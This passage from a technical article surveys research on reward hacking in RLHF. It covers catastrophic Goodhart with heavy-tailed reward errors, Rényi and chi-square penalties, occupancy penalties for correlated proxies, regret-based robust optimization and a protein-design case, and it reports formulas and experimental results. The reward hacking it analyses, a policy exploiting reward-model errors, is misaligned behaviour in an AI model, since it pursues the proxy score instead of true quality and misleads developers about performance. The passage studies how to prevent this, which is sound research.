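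Suppose that under the reference policy the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. Raising the share of rewards above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1 per cent increases the average reward by 15, at a KL divergence of 0.15 from the reference. Raising the share of rewards above one million to one in 100,000 gives the same increase at a divergence of 0.0003. If true quality is not heavy-tailed, a policy this close to the reference can hardly be better than it, so the high reward is almost entirely error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

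They also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, average quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each output by exp(β × error) × exp(β × quality). Because error and quality are independent, the second factor raises average quality whatever the first does. The tails must be lighter than exponential, because otherwise the regularized problem has no optimal policy once the penalty is weak enough.

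To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. Using the best one in 1 per cent of answers would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35, so this method would not lead to catastrophic Goodhart.

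Light-tailed error is not enough, however, unless it is also independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normally distributed, and the error has mean zero at every level of quality but is large only when quality lies between −1 and 1. Selecting for ever higher reward then selects for large errors, and average quality approaches 1, the upper end of that range, instead of increasing without limit. (The paper misstates this limit as 0.) They suspect that such dependence explains why over-optimization occurs with reward models that appear light-tailed. They also think the KL penalty alone cannot account for the success of RLHF so far.

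*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the failure of KL and proposed replacing it with Rényi divergences. These approach KL as their order falls to 1, and higher orders penalize large increases in probability more heavily. The divergence of order 2 is ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-square divergence. If the reward has standard deviation σ under the reference policy, no policy can raise the average reward by more than σ√χ², so capping this divergence also caps the gain from errors.

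In the example with tail 1/t³, moving the threshold from 1,000 to one million cuts the KL divergence by a factor of about 500, but raises the Rényi divergence of order 2 from 11.5 to 18.4. Zhang, Li and colleagues proved finite reward guarantees for a broad class of heavy tails. They then tested the penalty on artificially heavy-tailed rewards and on attacks that insert tokens the reward model overrates. In both, higher-order penalties reduced the extreme rewards and kept the learned reward closer to the gold reward than KL did.

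### Penalizing where the policy goes

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start with an assumption about reward errors rather than with a penalty. They reject robust sets that limit the error at each state and action, such as those of Derman and colleagues, because in realistic cases a learned or hand-written proxy reward can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. They assume only that the proxy has a correlation c > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

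Let g be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, and let χ² be the chi-square divergence between their occupancy measures. With each reward measured in its own standard deviations under the base policy, the gain in true reward is at least

(g − √((1 − c²)χ²)) / c.

The penalty strength thus follows from the correlation. With c = 0.8, the user subtracts 0.6 standard deviations of the proxy reward times √χ².

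Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, replaced this bound with the exact worst case. The true reward, in standard units, is c times the proxy plus √(1 − c²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The adversary chooses the remainder, and the worst choice gives a gain of

**c g − √(1 − c²) √(χ² − g²).**

With c = 0.8, g = 1 and χ² = 2, the worst case is 0.20, while the earlier bound gives 0.19. Both expressions are positive exactly when g² > (1 − c²)χ², so the revision doesn't prove any additional policy safe from reward hacking, though it does change how policies rank.

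This set allows much larger errors on rare outputs than the KL set does. If errors average zero and have standard deviation σ under the base policy, the learned reward may overrate a group of outputs with total probability p by up to σ/√p. When p is one in a million, that is 1,000σ. As with the KL set, there is no guarantee for a policy that produces outputs the base policy never produces.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in five environments, with five training runs for each setting. The table gives the median true reward at the best penalty strength.

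| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The glucose task shows why occupancy matters. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes actions close to the base policy's, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no penalty on actions alone can bound the loss of true reward for correlated proxies. Their result is consistent with the KL guarantee, which covers a different set of errors, those that are limited state by state.

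For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are the same, so the language-model row compares only KL with χ². The difference between them, 0.13, is smaller than the standard deviation across the KL runs, 0.27. Laidlaw and colleagues expect occupancy to matter more for language models that hold long conversations or use tools. All the results somewhat overstate what a user would get, because the experimenters picked the best penalty strength using the true reward, which a user cannot see.

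Liu and colleagues used the same five environments and reported better worst-case returns than the earlier method. Part of the improvement came from estimating occupancies more accurately, since the earlier method also became more robust when they trained its estimator longer. They then drew 1,000 reward functions at each of several correlations for the traffic and pandemic tasks. Over a wide range of correlations, their policies' rewards were higher on average and varied less.

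Their method needs a value for the correlation, and they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. A grid search gave values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

### Regret instead of the worst case

Robust optimization can also be too cautious for language models. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let the true rewards for a prompt differ from the learned ones by a total of at most δ, an L1 ball. But they minimize the worst-case regret, the shortfall from the best policy for the same true rewards. An adversary who lowers every policy's return then gains nothing. The worst-case regret of a policy π is

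δ + max over i of (rᵢ − δπᵢ) − π·r.

The adversary adds δ to the reward of the answer with the largest rᵢ − δπᵢ, which is one with a high learned reward that the policy seldom gives. In the two-action example of the first section, with rewards 1 and 0.8 and a budget of 0.5, the ordinary robust agent plays each action half the time. The regret-minimizing agent plays the higher-reward action 70 per cent of the time, so it still uses the reward model's ranking.

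Wang and colleagues compared four methods by the highest gold reward each reached during training. Their regret method reached 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, both standard algorithms, and 0.79 for ordinary worst-case optimization. An exact worst-case guarantee therefore doesn't ensure good results when the uncertainty set describes the errors poorly. The regret method has no KL penalty in its objective and uses the KL divergence only to adjust δ during training.

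### An application to designing proteins

Jiralerspong and colleagues used the reward-robust interpretation while developing their algorithm for building proteins and other objects one part at a time. They divide the reward model's error on a finished object among the steps that built it. This makes the uncertainty set s-rectangular, so their Fenchel-robust theorem applies.

With a KL penalty at every step, the limits for the separate steps add up to (1/β) ln(1/p), where p is the reference probability of the whole sequence. This matches the limit given above for a single output. For a protein of 237 amino acids and a uniform reference over 20 choices, the limit is 710 at β = 1. In the experiments, the reward was the predicted quality in standard deviations times a factor of between 4 and 256, so a reward of 710 corresponds to 178 standard deviations at a factor of 4 and 2.8 at a factor of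 256.

The chosen operator, general mellowmax, balances the accumulation that entropy causes against the dilution that a KL penalty causes. It computes the value of a state as

(1/ω) ln Σ d(a)^q exp(ωQ(a)).

Here ω is an inverse temperature, d is a softmax of the Q-values with inverse temperature α, and q sets the balance between the two penalties. With k actions, the operator can exceed the highest Q-value by at most (1 − q) ln k/ω and fall below it by at most q ln k/(qα + ω). For each pair of α and ω in the experiments, the value of q that makes these limits equal is between 0.51 and 0.62.

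On the fluorescent-protein task, however, q = 0.25 gave the best score, the 2.95 reported earlier, while PPO scored 0.66. Each score is an average over 15 runs and is based on 100 candidates that had to differ from one another in at least 60 places. The new method generated 120 proteins per second during training, compared with 8 for PPO. When Jiralerspong and colleagues multiplied the generative flow network's reward by up to 8,192, its score rose but did not match the new method's. On two tasks with shorter sequences, the new method matched the alternatives or beat them by smaller margins.

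The robust interpretation helped explain this operator more than it determined its form. Accumulation and dilution are enough to motivate a mixture of penalties, and the theorem doesn't specify which mixture to use. The experiment also did not test robustness.

### Choosing a penalty from the expected errors

The strongest practical argument for the robust interpretation is that it connects the penalty coefficient to something a user can measure. Suppose people score a sample of the reference model's answers, and the reward model's errors turn out to be normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average of exp(βΔr) is then exp(β²σ²/2). For a policy at KL divergence K from the reference, the true reward is at least the learned reward minus

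K/β + βσ²/2.

This allowance is smallest at β = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). With σ = 0.5 and K = 10, that β is about 8.9, and the learned reward should overstate the true one by at most 2.24. If the errors look heavy-tailed, a chi-square or Rényi penalty is the better choice.

One experiment supports the view that the penalty compensates for overrated outputs. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares training with and without a KL penalty on two reward models. The penalty made the policy much better when the reward model was an ordinary one, but was unnecessary when the reward model had been fine-tuned to avoid overestimates.

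The main objection is that the KL set is derived from the penalty rather than from any knowledge of how reward models fail. The set does allow larger errors on rarer outputs, which is roughly the right form. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) explains that when a policy drifts from the data the reward model was trained on, it reaches regions where the reward model is less reliable, and training then amplifies the errors.

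But the KL limit grows slowly as an output's probability p falls, only tripling between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million. If a reward model learned about each kind of output separately, from that kind's share of the training data, its typical error would grow in proportion to 1/√p, or a hundredfold over the same range. The limit for the chi-square set grows at the same rate. Real reward models generalize between kinds of output, so neither formula is likely to be exact.

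Measuring the errors doesn't fully solve the problem either. A sample of 10,000 answers from the reference model has a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that occurs once in a million answers. With β = 10 and an error of 3, training multiplies the probability of answers with that flaw by about e³⁰ relative to equally good ones without it, so they become nearly all of the output.
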